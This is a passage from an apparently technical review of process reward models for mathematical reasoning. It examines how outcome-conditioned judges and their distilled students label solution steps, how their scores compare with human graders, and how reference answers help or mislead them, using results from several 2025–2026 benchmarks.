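They also built a second training set using only the final answer, without the step labels. They kept an analysis if its verdict on the last step agreed with whether the final answer was right. This left 128,000 analyses, compared with 65,000 when they filtered by step labels, but the student trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a solver's search. Filtering by the final answer checks only the last verdict, so an analysis can misjudge earlier steps and still be kept.

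Another option without human labels is to require two automatic methods to agree. Zhao and colleagues labelled steps with a variant of Monte Carlo estimation, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B judge the same steps in words and with short programs that it could run. If the two methods disagreed on any step, they discarded the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues, who had no second set of labels to compare with, kept about 94% of their data.

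Zhao and colleagues also measured how much written reasoning helped by training two 7-billion-parameter students on the same data. The one that answered yes or no immediately had an average F1 of 60.0, and the one that first wrote its reasoning and ran code scored 75.2. Most of the gain came from the reasoning. With a majority vote over eight attempts, a student with reasoning alone scored 78.8, one with code alone scored 69.6, and one with both scored 80.5.

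Xiong and colleagues found a case where writing an analysis before judging didn't help the student. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on analyses whose verdicts matched Monte Carlo labels, and it scored 23.1 on ProcessBench, slightly below a plain classifier at 24.1. The generative student beat the classifier only when they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched the label, and its score rose to 36.2. With 7 billion parameters and the same reinforcement learning, a student that reasoned first scored 60.5, compared with 47.9 for one that didn't. Fine-tuning alone may have been enough for Khalifa and colleagues because they started from models that already reasoned at length, while Xiong and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-following models.

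Khalifa and colleagues noticed that generative students' scores cluster near 0 and 1, since the reasoning usually favors one verdict clearly by the time the student gives a score. They also noticed that a student that has rejected one step becomes more likely to reject the following ones. A classifier doesn't have its own earlier verdicts in its input, though it can still react to an earlier error.

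Zheng and colleagues describe their student as a generative verifier that produces a reason and a label for each step, but they don't say which comes first. Their teacher judge's output format puts the score before the reason. If the student copied that order, its reason for a step could not affect that step's label. The difference between 60.0 and 75.2 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of what might be lost, although the student could still use its reasons for earlier steps.

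The reasons also make it harder to leave the gold answer out of the student's input, because the teacher may quote it, for example by noting that a step gives 50 when the answer is 100. A student without the gold answer would learn to cite a number it doesn't have, and in use it would have to make one up.

### Teachers that know more than their students

An older theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist called *learning using privileged information* in 2009, deals with teachers who see things that their students can't. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) explains it with a medical example. A program has to decide from an image of a biopsy whether the tissue is cancerous. During training, each image comes with an oncologist's written report. The program won't have these reports when it is in use, so it has to learn what it can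 from them during training.

In symbols, each training example is a triplet (x, x*, y), where x is the image, x* the report and y the correct diagnosis. The method of Lopez-Paz and colleagues has three stages:

1. Train a teacher to predict y from the privileged input x*.
2. Record the teacher's predicted probabilities, s, for all the examples.
3. Train a student that sees only x to match both y and s.

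If f(x) is the student's prediction and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the student minimises the average of

(1 − λ) ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ ℓ(s, f(x))

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher and how much it learns from the correct answers. Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe pure imitation (λ = 1) as a policy of not attempting anything the teacher couldn't do. With a smaller λ, a bad teacher does less harm to the student.

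A PRM that sees only the problem and the steps so far fits this scheme fairly well. Its input is x, the gold answer and the rest of the trace are x*, and y is whether the step is really correct. But nobody has recorded y, so λ is 1 and the student trains only on the teacher's labels. These labels are also zeros and ones, without the probabilities that would indicate which cases were difficult for the teacher.

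A student may need fewer examples if its teacher is well informed. In the theory that Lopez-Paz and colleagues draw on, a learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n on a hard problem and 1/n on an easy one, where n is the number of examples. A thousand examples at the fast rate reduce the error about as much as a million at the slow one. Privileged information can make the teacher's problem easy, and the student may then learn faster from the teacher than from labels alone. But the student must be able to approximate the teacher's predictions from its own input. If a label depends on how the trace ends, a student that sees only the beginning can't do that, however many examples it has.

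The final answer may also be a rather poor kind of privileged information. Some evidence comes from training solvers by *self-distillation*, in which a model with extra information in its prompt teaches a copy of itself that has only the problem. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), one task required calculations in base 9. When the teacher had a full reference solution, the student learned to write up to 89% of its calculations in base 9. When the teacher had only the final answer, the figure stayed below 4%, and the teacher didn't write its calculations in base 9 either. The experiment tested solvers rather than judges, but it suggests that a model can know the final answer without knowing how to reach it.

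Privileged information can also do harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, reports that self-distillation lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms, and links the drop to the confidence of a teacher that already knows the answer.

One remedy is to listen to the teacher only when it is right. Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*, did this for a PRM that scores steps about images, such as "E is to the left of R". The teacher and the student are the same model with two different inputs. The student sees the full image, and the teacher sees a version that plays down the irrelevant objects. Both get the same question, earlier steps and current step. A program generated the images, so it can also check whether each step is true. The teacher's prediction counts only if it meets two conditions:

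- The teacher predicts the verified label.
- The teacher gives that label a higher probability than the student does.

The student always learns from the verified label. Removing the two conditions lowered the results by 0.8 points on one benchmark and 0.9 on another. Removing the teacher lowered them by 1.7 and 1.1 points, so using the teacher without the conditions was still better than not using it.

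An outcome-conditioned judge differs from this teacher in two ways. First, no program can check the labels of ordinary mathematical steps written in prose, so the two conditions can't be based on such a check. Second, the teacher's simplified image contains nothing that is missing from the student's full image, so the student could in principle have worked out the teacher's verdict, whereas a student that sees only the first three steps of a trace lacks the last three, which the judge can see.

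### What a student learns from the prefix alone

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, show that imitation can fail when the teacher acts on information the student can't see. In one of their examples, the student chooses among several doors. Suppose there are four. Opening the first earns 1 point and requires a fixed code, which the student can learn by trial and error. One of the other three doors earns 2 points and the remaining two lose 2 points each, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and always opens it. A student that imitates the teacher sees it open each of the three doors equally often, so it learns to pick one of them at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would do better to ignore the teacher and learn the code.

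They prove more generally that a student which perfectly minimises the cross-entropy with a better-informed teacher learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student. For a PRM, these are traces with the same beginning and different endings.

The formula for this case takes only elementary probability. Fix a problem and a prefix, the steps up to and including the one to be scored. Many traces could continue from there, and the student can't tell which of them the teacher was reading. Define three numbers for this prefix:

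- v is the chance that the trace ends in the gold answer.
- a is the chance that the teacher accepts the step when the trace does end in the gold answer.
- b is the chance that the teacher accepts it when the trace doesn't.

A fraction v of the traces end in the gold answer and the teacher accepts the step in a fraction a of those. The other 1 − v end elsewhere and the teacher accepts the step in a fraction b of them. The overall chance q that the label is 1 is therefore

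q = va + (1 − v)b = b + v(a − b)

If the student gives this prefix the score p, its expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so the best-fitting score is q = b + v(a − b).

The student's score depends partly on v, the value of the prefix, even though the teacher was asked whether the step is correct and nobody ran any continuations from it. With a single solver, v is the value as defined earlier, and with fourteen it is an average over the solvers that might have written those steps.

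As an invented example, suppose the teacher accepts a flawed step 40% of the time when the final answer is right (a = 0.4) and 10% of the time when the final answer is wrong (b = 0.1). If the solver usually recovers from the flaw or gets lucky, so that v = 0.9, the student's score for the step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. If the solver rarely recovers, so that v = 0.1, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13, even though the step is just as wrong in both cases.

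With a cut-off of 0.5, the student would reject the step either way, so the difference might not matter to someone who only wants to find the first error. It matters more when ranking traces by their scores. A more lenient teacher can also change the verdict. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values, the same two values of v give scores of 0.65 and 0.25, and the student accepts the flawed step whenever the solver has more than a 60% chance of reaching the gold answer.

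The symmetry argument about x + y = 10 is an example of this. It almost always leads to the gold answer in the xy problem, so v is close to 1 and the student's score is close to a. It almost never does in the x² + y² problem, so v is close to 0 and the score is close to b. If a is larger than b, a student that learned these labels well would therefore give the same bad argument a higher score in the xy problem.

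The gap a − b determines how much the value v affects the score. If the teacher's label doesn't depend on how the trace ends, then a = b and v disappears from the formula. If the teacher accepts every step of a trace with a right answer and rejects every step of the others, then a = 1, b = 0, and the student's score is exactly v, which makes the student a value model.

A perfect judge of correctness would have no gap, because later steps can't change whether a step is true and follows from the earlier ones. Any gap is then a sign of mistakes in the labels, for example because the judge rechecks only the wrong-answer traces. Necessity is different because it can depend on later steps. A solver might calculate the area of a triangle in step 3 and use it in step 7 of one trace but never in another, so a judge that considers necessity can label step 3 differently in the two traces without making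 a mistake.

The formula describes a student with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit it. A model trained on 33,000 traces will rarely see the same prefix twice, so it has to generalise from prefixes that look similar. It might learn less of the value than the formula predicts if correctness is easier to recognise than future success, or more if confident, tidy writing is a good predictor of a right answer. Reasoning in words doesn't by itself avoid the problem, since a generative student that perfectly matches its teacher's outputs will give the same score on average across its possible analyses.

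Giving the student the gold answer, as Zheng and colleagues do, changes v but does not remove it. The student can compare the gold answer with the answer the trace seems to be heading toward. If the gold answer is 100 and the solver has just set x = y = 5, the student can infer that the trace is heading toward 50. Its estimate of v then moves close to 0 or 1, and its score moves close to b or a. The student therefore reproduces the teacher's two standards more faithfully, including any unfairness between them.

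A student that reads the whole trace before labelling any step doesn't need to predict the ending. ScalePRM (2025) gives the model the problem and the complete solution, and the model then writes a verdict on each step in order. If this student also gets the gold answer, it has the same information as the teacher and can learn a and b separately instead of blending them. But it is trained only on finished solutions, so it isn't suited to scoring steps while a solver is still working.

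## How closely the judge and its student agree with human graders

Zheng and colleagues compared their judge and student with human graders on ReasoningMath-Plus, their set of 150 problems with reasoning skeletons. Most are puzzles in algebra (71) or number theory (51). The 14 solvers each wrote one trace per problem, which makes 2,100 traces, and 996 of these reached the right answer. Three annotators with undergraduate degrees in mathematics or a related field graded each trace from 0 to 10, and the team averaged the three grades. The rubric works as follows:

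- A trace gets up to 7 points for covering the steps of the skeleton. If it covers m of the L steps, it gets 7 × m/L, and wrong steps don't count.
- It gets 3 points if the final answer is right and none otherwise.
- It can lose up to 1 point each for repetition, for insufficient rigour and for an early error. If the first serious error is in step k, the deduction for it is 1 − (k − 1)/L.

Suppose a skeleton has five steps. A trace that covers four of them, has its first serious error in step 3 and still reaches the right answer scores 5.6 + 3 − 0.6 = 8.

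The outcome-conditioned judge and the student use neither the skeleton nor this rubric, only their average step label on a 10-point scale.

### The agreement figures

Pearson's correlation, R, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Averaged across the solvers, R with the human scores was 0.639 for the teacher judge and 0.602 for the student.

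Two other statistics depend only on the order of the scores. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, and for the student it was 0.684. Kendall's τ is the share of trace pairs that the two scorers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The student's τ was 0.565, so if there were no ties, the student would agree with the human graders about which of two traces is better 78% of the time.

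Quadratic weighted kappa, κ, also depends on whether the scores are at the same level:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two scores for the same trace) / (mean squared difference if the scores are paired at random)

Suppose people score three traces 4, 6 and 8, and a program scores them 1, 3 and 5. The program's scores have the same order and spacing as the human scores, so R is 1. But each score is three points too low, so κ is only 1 − 9/14.33 = 0.37.

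The much smaller student model agreed with human graders almost as closely as the teacher judge did, with a κ of 0.568 compared with 0.608.

Whether a correlation of 0.6 is good depends on how well the three annotators agreed with one another, which Zheng and colleagues don't report. The judge is nearly as good as a person if two careful graders typically correlate at 0.7 on these traces, but much worse if they correlate at 0.95.

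### Why did the judge with more information do worse?

The reference-guided judge had a skeleton of the derivation, yet its agreement with human graders was only κ = 0.436. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a judge without a derivation is more flexible and, like a human grader, accepts valid solutions that differ from the skeleton.

The explanation is plausible, but the human graders also worked from the skeleton, which accounted for 7 of their 10 points, so a strict grader would have marked down an unusual route too. To test the explanation, one would have to check whether the two judges disagreed mostly on traces that took a different valid route.

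The formula for the reference-guided score, the Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS), may also matter. Like the other scores, it starts with 10 times the average step label. It then subtracts two penalties, with a minimum total of 0.

The *length penalty* depends on how far the number of steps in the trace, n, is from the number in the reference, L:

r = |n − L| / L, penalty = 4r eʳ, up to a maximum of 3 points

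The formula multiplies the penalty by 1.5 if the trace is shorter than the reference. With a five-step reference, a seven-step trace loses 2.4 points and an eight-step trace loses the full 3, even if every step is right. This fits poorly with the purpose of the skeletons, which are meant to list the essential claims without dictating a solution's length.

The *first-error penalty* is largest when the solver goes wrong early. It uses the hazard, which is the chance that the first error comes at a given step if there has been none so far. Zheng and colleagues estimated this from the traces of the 14 solvers, where first errors were most common in steps 3 to 5. If H(t) is the sum of the hazards up to step t, and H_max is the largest value it reaches, a first error at step t costs

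5 × (1 − H(t − 1) / H_max)

An error in step 1 costs the full 5 points, and one after step 25 costs nothing.

Together, the penalties lowered the solvers' average scores by about 2.7 to 3.2 points. As in the example above, a scorer that is about three points too low can have a high R and a poor κ, and the published figures fit this pattern. In a separate comparison of candidate judges, the reference-guided score had an R of 0.64, about the same as the outcome-conditioned judge's. But it also did worse on the two rank statistics, which a uniform shift can't explain. The length penalty might explain this, because it varies from trace to trace, and so might the alternative routes.

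Zheng and colleagues also subtracted the same penalties from the scores of the two scorers that had no skeleton. The student's R rose from 0.604 to 0.633, and the teacher's only from 0.637 to 0.642. (The starting values differ slightly from those in the main comparison.) They conclude that simple rules pick up structural failures that the step labels miss.

But some of this gain comes from how the penalties were designed and tuned. The human rubric also deducts points for early errors, so doing the same should bring any scorer closer to it. The team also chose the penalty sizes that gave the best agreement with human ratings on a separate validation set. And the length penalty requires a reference length, so the adjusted student still needs information from an expert's solution.

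### Most solvers get similar scores from the student

The student's average score was 8.50 for the best solver and 6.58 for the worst, about 23% lower. Under HCRS, the worst solver scored about 52% lower than the best. Zheng and colleagues attribute the student's narrower range to averaging, which gives a flawed solution credit for every step that is valid on its own.

Suppose a ten-step trace has a misreading of the problem in step 1 but correct reasoning from there. If the student marks only step 1 as wrong, the trace scores 9. HCRS would subtract 5 points for the early error, leaving 4 before any length penalty. HCRS also starts from an average, so averaging compresses the scores only when nothing else penalizes an early error heavily.

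A lenient student would produce the same pattern. A score of 6.58 means that the student accepted about two thirds of the steps in a typical trace by the worst solver, but fewer than half of all the traces ended in the right answer. The averages could mean that most steps in failed solutions are correct or that the student misses many errors.

Compression doesn't change the order of the solvers, so it does little harm to a ranking. It is more of a problem when discarding bad traces with a fixed cut-off, because good and bad traces may score only a point or two apart.

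### How much agreement comes from the final answer

Both the judge and the student have access to the gold answer, and the human score includes 3 points for reaching it. A scorer's ratings could therefore correlate with the human scores even if it ignored the steps.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Since 47% of the traces had the right answer, the 3 answer points have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Suppose that the rest of the human score has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to whether the answer is right. A program that outputs only "right" or "wrong" would then have a correlation with the human score of

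1.5 / √(1.5² + 2²) = 0.60

That is almost exactly the student's result. The standard deviation of 2 is invented, and with a standard deviation of 3 the correlation would be 0.45. But traces that cover more of the skeleton presumably reach the right answer more often, which would raise the correlation. Zheng and colleagues don't report how such a program would have done, or how well their scorers match the human score once the answer points are removed.

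They also didn't run the judge with the gold answer deleted from its prompt. This would have been the most informative control, and it would have taken little extra work. Without it, the study can't show whether knowing the answer made the judge better or worse, or had no effect.

The team chose Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher from a group of candidates that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its scores agreed best with the human ones. But the team tested the candidates with the reference-guided prompt, so it found the best judge with a skeleton and then used that judge without one. It also tested them on the same 2,100 traces as the later comparison, which may make Gemini 3 Pro look slightly better than it is.

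All these statistics compare whole traces, which is their most serious limitation for training a PRM. Suppose a ten-step trace has errors in steps 3 and 4, but the judge rejects steps 8 and 9 instead. The trace still scores 8, as it would if the judge had found the real errors, but four of the ten labels are wrong. The student learns from the step labels, so agreement on the total is weak evidence that it is learning to judge steps correctly.

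### Tests on steps that people have labelled

Benchmarks with a human label on every step avoid this problem. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Labelling all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, with three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours. Annotators marked a step wrong if it was not properly justified or relied on an earlier error.

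The judges in this test had no reference answer, and most of the problems, such as proofs, have no short answer. The results therefore show how well a judge does using only its own mathematical ability, which an outcome-conditioned judge also has to rely on for most steps. The table shows some of the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues tested. F1 is the same harmonic mean as in ProcessBench, but calculated over individual steps. Random guessing would score 50.

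| Judge or PRM | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 |

The weaker judges failed by accepting nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B, which She and colleagues used as a teacher, caught only a tenth of the wrong steps, so filtering its analyses against human labels, as they did, was probably essential. Qwen3-8B, which Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned into their student, caught just over a third. The strict rule about earlier errors makes these figures look worse, because a judge that misses one error will often accept all the steps that follow from it.

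On the same benchmark, a judge can score much higher at rejecting flawed solutions than at finding the first wrong step. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 63% of them. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 58% and 23%. The two tasks used different prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised the F1 of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. They guess that checking a solution is sequential work, which many quick attempts can't replace.

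Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied why a small judge accepts bad steps. When Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted a step, its analysis often just repeated the faulty calculation. In one solution, (x − 16 + 100) − 25 became x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge copied the result and approved it. They suspected that the verdict was already set before the model wrote the analysis. To test this, they recorded the model's internal activations at the paragraph break just before it discussed a wrong step, in runs where it accepted the step and runs where it rejected it. Adding the average difference between the two sets of runs to the activations made the judge stricter, and it then caught the mistake in this example.

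A stricter judge also rejected more correct solutions, so differences between judges on these benchmarks partly reflect how strict they are, not only their mathematical ability. This also means that a written reason doesn't guarantee that the judge has checked anything.

Pooling several runs is another way to make a judge stricter. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution in Hard2Verify and rejected a step if any run marked it wrong. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps but raised more false alarms. When the model first rewrote each proof as separate claims with explicit premises and checked them one by one, it caught about as many errors and raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Errors in research papers were much harder to catch. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected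 an error, eight runs of either method missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in July 2026 on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The first measure was whether a model correctly accepted or rejected each proof. The second also required its explanation and the location of the error to match the experts'. The average F1 was 9 points lower on the second measure, and GPT-5.5's F1 fell from 76.0 to 64.9.

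Not all newer models are lenient like the weaker judges of 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 was lenient, accepting 96% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but also 21% of the valid ones, and Kong and colleagues attribute nearly all of those wrong rejections to excessive strictness about matters such as notation and conventional omissions. Students trained on labels from these two judges would learn quite different standards for what counts as a bad step.

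### Judges that have the answer and must check the reasoning

*PRIME*, from February 2026, most closely matches the situation of an outcome-conditioned judge. It contains 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and the judge typically gets only the final result as a reference. Eighteen experts labeled whether each solution's final answer is right and whether the solution as a whole is valid. A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, called a "lucky guess", counts as invalid. In a preliminary sample of model solutions to 2,500 problems, 17% were lucky guesses.

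The benchmark also includes models built mainly to compare final answers, which gives some idea of how accurate a judge can be without assessing the reasoning. One of these, CompassVerifier-32B, was right about the final answer 88.7% of the time and about the whole solution 73.3% of the time. Qwen3-8B reached 77.3% on whole solutions, only four points more. Gemini 3 Pro, which Zheng and colleagues used as their teacher, reached 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 88.6%. A strong judge therefore gets information from the derivation that it couldn't get from the answer alone, although these are again verdicts on whole solutions.

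Lucky guesses remained difficult to judge. CompassVerifier-32B gave the right verdict on 4.7% of them, Qwen3-8B on 29.4% and gpt-oss-120B on 45.9%. The test didn't include Gemini 3 Pro.

Two features of the benchmark make these figures lower than they would be on ordinary solutions. The team kept only solutions on which gpt-oss-120B gave conflicting judgments over eight attempts, which excludes the easy cases and lowers that model's own score in particular. The prompt also tells the judge to presume that the process is correct unless it finds a fundamental error, which favours acceptance. Zheng and colleagues' prompt has no such presumption, but its instruction to "pass" when the answers match might have a similar effect.

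## Where the final answer helps the judge and where it misleads it

Zheng and colleagues never ran their judge without the gold answer, but *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that test. It keeps the traces the same and changes the solution that the judge can compare them with.

### Judges with good and bad references

The traces were 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts at mathematics problems, split into numbered sentences. For each incorrect attempt, human experts marked the first sentence where the reasoning went wrong. The judges were Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and a state-of-the-art model that the paper doesn't name. Each judge assessed all 100 traces three times, once with its own solution to the problem, once with a correct solution and once with a deliberately wrong one.

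| Judge | Reference solution | Verdicts that match the answer check (of 100) | Correct traces rejected (of 50) | First error located to within one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | its own | 88 | 11 | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | true | 91 | 9 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | wrong | 60 | 36 | 42% |
| Gemma3-27B | its own | 86 | 14 | 39% |
| Gemma3-27B | true | 93 | 7 | 52% |
| Gemma3-27B | wrong | 51 | 44 | 44% |
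| Unnamed model | its own | 91 | 9 | 82% |
| Unnamed model | true | 92 | 8 | 80% |
| Unnamed model | wrong | 81 | 15 | 73% |

(The paper defines its two kinds of disagreement inconsistently. The column of rejected traces follows the reading that fits its numbers and its explanation of them.)

The true solution improved the verdicts of all three judges, but only by three, seven and one traces out of 100. The wrong solution worsened them by far more, especially for the two weaker judges.

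These verdicts were scored against a program that checks only the final answer. A judge with a true solution could therefore score 100 just by comparing the two final answers. It would also lose a point each time it rightly rejected a solution with a correct answer but bad reasoning.

Locating the first error is a better test of whether a judge followed the reasoning, and on this test the true solution clearly helped only Gemma3-27B. The unnamed model's results hardly changed, and Qwen3-32B's got worse. Han and colleagues write that a correct reference improves both the verdicts and how well judges locate errors, but their numbers support the second claim only for Gemma3-27B.

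The judges' own solutions were right for 65, 67 and 93 of the 100 traces, so the two weaker judges were better at judging than at solving. Han and colleagues suggest that finding a mistake is easier than solving a problem from scratch. It may also be that when a problem is too hard for the judge, the trace is probably wrong too, and two wrong answers seldom match. The judge then correctly rejects the trace, but only because the answers differ. Even with a deliberately wrong reference, the judges rejected 45 or 46 of the 50 incorrect traces.

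Cliff trains solvers by reinforcement learning. The judge finds the first mistake in a failed trace, and training discourages the text from that point on, with little effect on the correct text before it. Before looking for mistakes, the judge solves the problem, and a program compares its final answer with the gold answer. If they differ, the judge isn't used for that problem, and the solver learns only from whether its final answers are right.

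Without the filter, solvers trained with the two weaker judges lost about two points of average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The two solvers trained with the strongest judge lost 0.8 and 0.3 points. For the solver Phi-4-mini, removing the filter eliminated the benefit of using a weaker judge. It averaged 49.7 and 48.3 with the two weaker judges and no filter, compared with 49.8 when trained on final answers alone.

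The ablation probably measures more than the filter's effect. Han and colleagues present the unfiltered version as a test of training without ground truth, so the judge's verdicts apparently also replaced the program's check of the solver's answers. Either way, a gold answer helps a judge more if the judge often solves problems incorrectly.

All of these judges saw a whole worked solution, but it helped only one of them locate the first error. An outcome-conditioned judge sees only the solution's final answer, which probably helps even less.

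### Right answers reached through wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues found that 996 traces in their benchmark reached the right answer, but 66 of these (6.63%) had a process score of 3 or less out of 10. They called these 66 lucky guesses.

The process score was HCRS, which comes from the reference-guided judge and includes penalties for length and early errors, so 6.63% is a poor estimate of how many right answers depend on a faulty step. A ten-step trace of the expected length with one false step starts at 9 and can lose at most 5 points for the error. It therefore scores at least 4 and doesn't count as a lucky guess, even if the answer depends on the false step. But if the reference has five steps, an eight-step trace whose only mistake is in step 1 falls from 8.75 to 0.75, and 3 of those 8 lost points are for length.

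The figure also doesn't show how the outcome-conditioned judge labelled the 66 traces. That judge scored the same set, so a comparison would have been easy, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one.

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They then randomly selected solutions with correct final answers and checked the steps by hand. A larger share of these solutions had a faulty step when the problems were harder. The solutions in ProcessBench follow the same pattern.

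A likely reason is that a mistake in a grade-school problem usually changes the final answer. In a competition problem, a solver can often find the right answer by trying a few small cases or guessing the pattern, and then write an argument that doesn't prove it. Rechecking only the solutions with wrong answers therefore does the most harm on hard problems.

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues also tested how well PRMs found the errors in the 521 ProcessBench traces that reach the correct final answer despite a flawed step. Except for the two they were releasing, every PRM averaged below 40% across the benchmark's four parts, and several were below 15%.

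Most of the PRMs were poor at finding errors of any kind, so these low rates alone don't show that a right final answer makes errors harder to find. Showing that requires comparing each PRM's results on these traces with its results on all faulty traces, as the table does for four PRMs. The first percentage in each cell is for all faulty traces, and the second is for those with a right final answer.

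| PRM | Source of its labels | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo estimation | 18.9 / 9.6 | 7.4 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people | 48.0 / 50.0 | 35.7 / 31.7 | 29.8 / 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and a judge, where they agreed | 68.0 / 68.1 | 55.7 / 48.4 | 55.2 / 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and a judge, where they agreed | 74.2 / 76.6 | 67.9 / 62.7 | 64.8 / 64.5 |

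The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did much worse when the final answer was right, as one would expect from labels that estimate value instead of correctness. The PRM trained on human labels and the two trained on filtered labels did about equally well on both sets, except for a modest drop on OlympiadBench. The first number in each cell also includes the right-answer traces, so the real contrast with wrong-answer traces is somewhat larger than these numbers show.

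So an error can be detected even when the final answer is right, and the blind spot seems to depend on the labels. However, the judge in this comparison had no gold answer. It is an open question whether an outcome-conditioned judge produces labels more like those in the first row or the last. If it marks every step correct whenever the final answer is correct, its labels will have the same blind spot as Monte Carlo labels.

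More recent results, such as *PRIME*'s low detection rates for lucky guesses, cover whole traces. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, published in September 2026, judges given a correct solution rejected 7 to 9 of the 50 traces with right answers. Some of those rejections were probably correct, but nobody reports how many.

One trace that did deserve it answers the question of how many three-digit numbers have an odd number of even digits. The solver first counts the numbers in which only the hundreds digit is even and gets 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The hundreds digit can't be 0, so it has only four even values and the count should be 100. The solver makes the opposite mistake for the tens digit and the units digit, with 100 each instead of 125. It also counts 125 numbers with three even digits, when there are 100. The mistakes cancel:

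- Solver: 125 + 100 + 100 + 125 = 450
- Correct count: 100 + 125 + 125 + 100 = 450

The solver then checks its work by counting the remaining numbers, gets 400 instead of 450, and reports 450 anyway.

Qwen3-32B rejected this trace and named the first miscount as the first mistake, even though its instructions favoured acceptance. They state that a solution with a matching final answer is almost always correct, and that the judge should reject it only for a concrete and undeniable error. The judge's written analysis mentions this rule and concludes that the miscount was such an error.

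A wrong product is about as clear as an error can be. The symmetry argument in the problem about x + y = 10 would be a harder test of the judge under the same instructions, because its conclusion is true and only the justification is missing. The instructions count an unjustified leap as an error, but they also tell the judge to accept a step when it is unsure.

### Sound steps in traces that end wrongly

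A wrong final answer can cause the opposite error, in which the judge blames a step that is fine.

In an example from Han and colleagues, 268 numbers are written around a circle so that any 20 consecutive numbers add up to 75. The numbers in positions 17, 83 and 144 are 3, 4 and 9, and the task is to find the number in position 210. Moving the window of 20 along by one place drops one number and adds another without changing the sum, so those two numbers are equal and the pattern repeats every 20 places. It also repeats every 268 places, which is once around the circle. It therefore repeats every 4 places, since 4 is the greatest common divisor of 20 and 268. Any 20 consecutive numbers contain five repeats of the pattern, so four consecutive numbers add up to 75 / 5 = 15. The three known numbers fill three of the four places in the pattern and position 210 falls in the fourth, so its number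 is 15 − 3 − 4 − 9 = −1.

The solver notices in sentence 5 that the pattern repeats every 20 places, but never finds the shorter period. In sentence 25 it states without giving a reason that position 10 must hold the same number as position 3, and answers 4.

Qwen3-32B marked sentence 5 as the first mistake, because the solver had assumed a period of 20 when the real one is 4. But a pattern that repeats every 4 places also repeats every 20, so sentence 5 is true. It just isn't enough to solve the problem. The human expert chose sentence 25. (Sentence 22 contains a slip in arithmetic, 75 − 16 = 69, but the solver never uses the result, and the instructions tell the judge to ignore such slips.)

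Cliff treats every sentence from the first error onwards as bad, so it marks 20 more sentences as bad with the judge's choice of first error than with the expert's.

The reference solution may have contributed to this. The trace stops following the reference's route through the period of 4 at sentence 5, so a judge that compares the two will find a difference there. An outcome-conditioned judge would have only the answer −1, so it might avoid this mistake. But it could still infer that the trace's answer of 4 is wrong and that some sentence must contain an error.

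It is hard to tell from the published numbers how often judges blame sound steps. Given a true solution, Qwen3-32B placed the first error more than one sentence away from the experts' choice in 43% of cases. But Han and colleagues report only the distance, so we can't tell how often the judge stopped too early and marked sound sentences as wrong, or stopped too late and accepted faulty ones. Their data come from labels on individual sentences, so they do show that judges sometimes blame sound steps.

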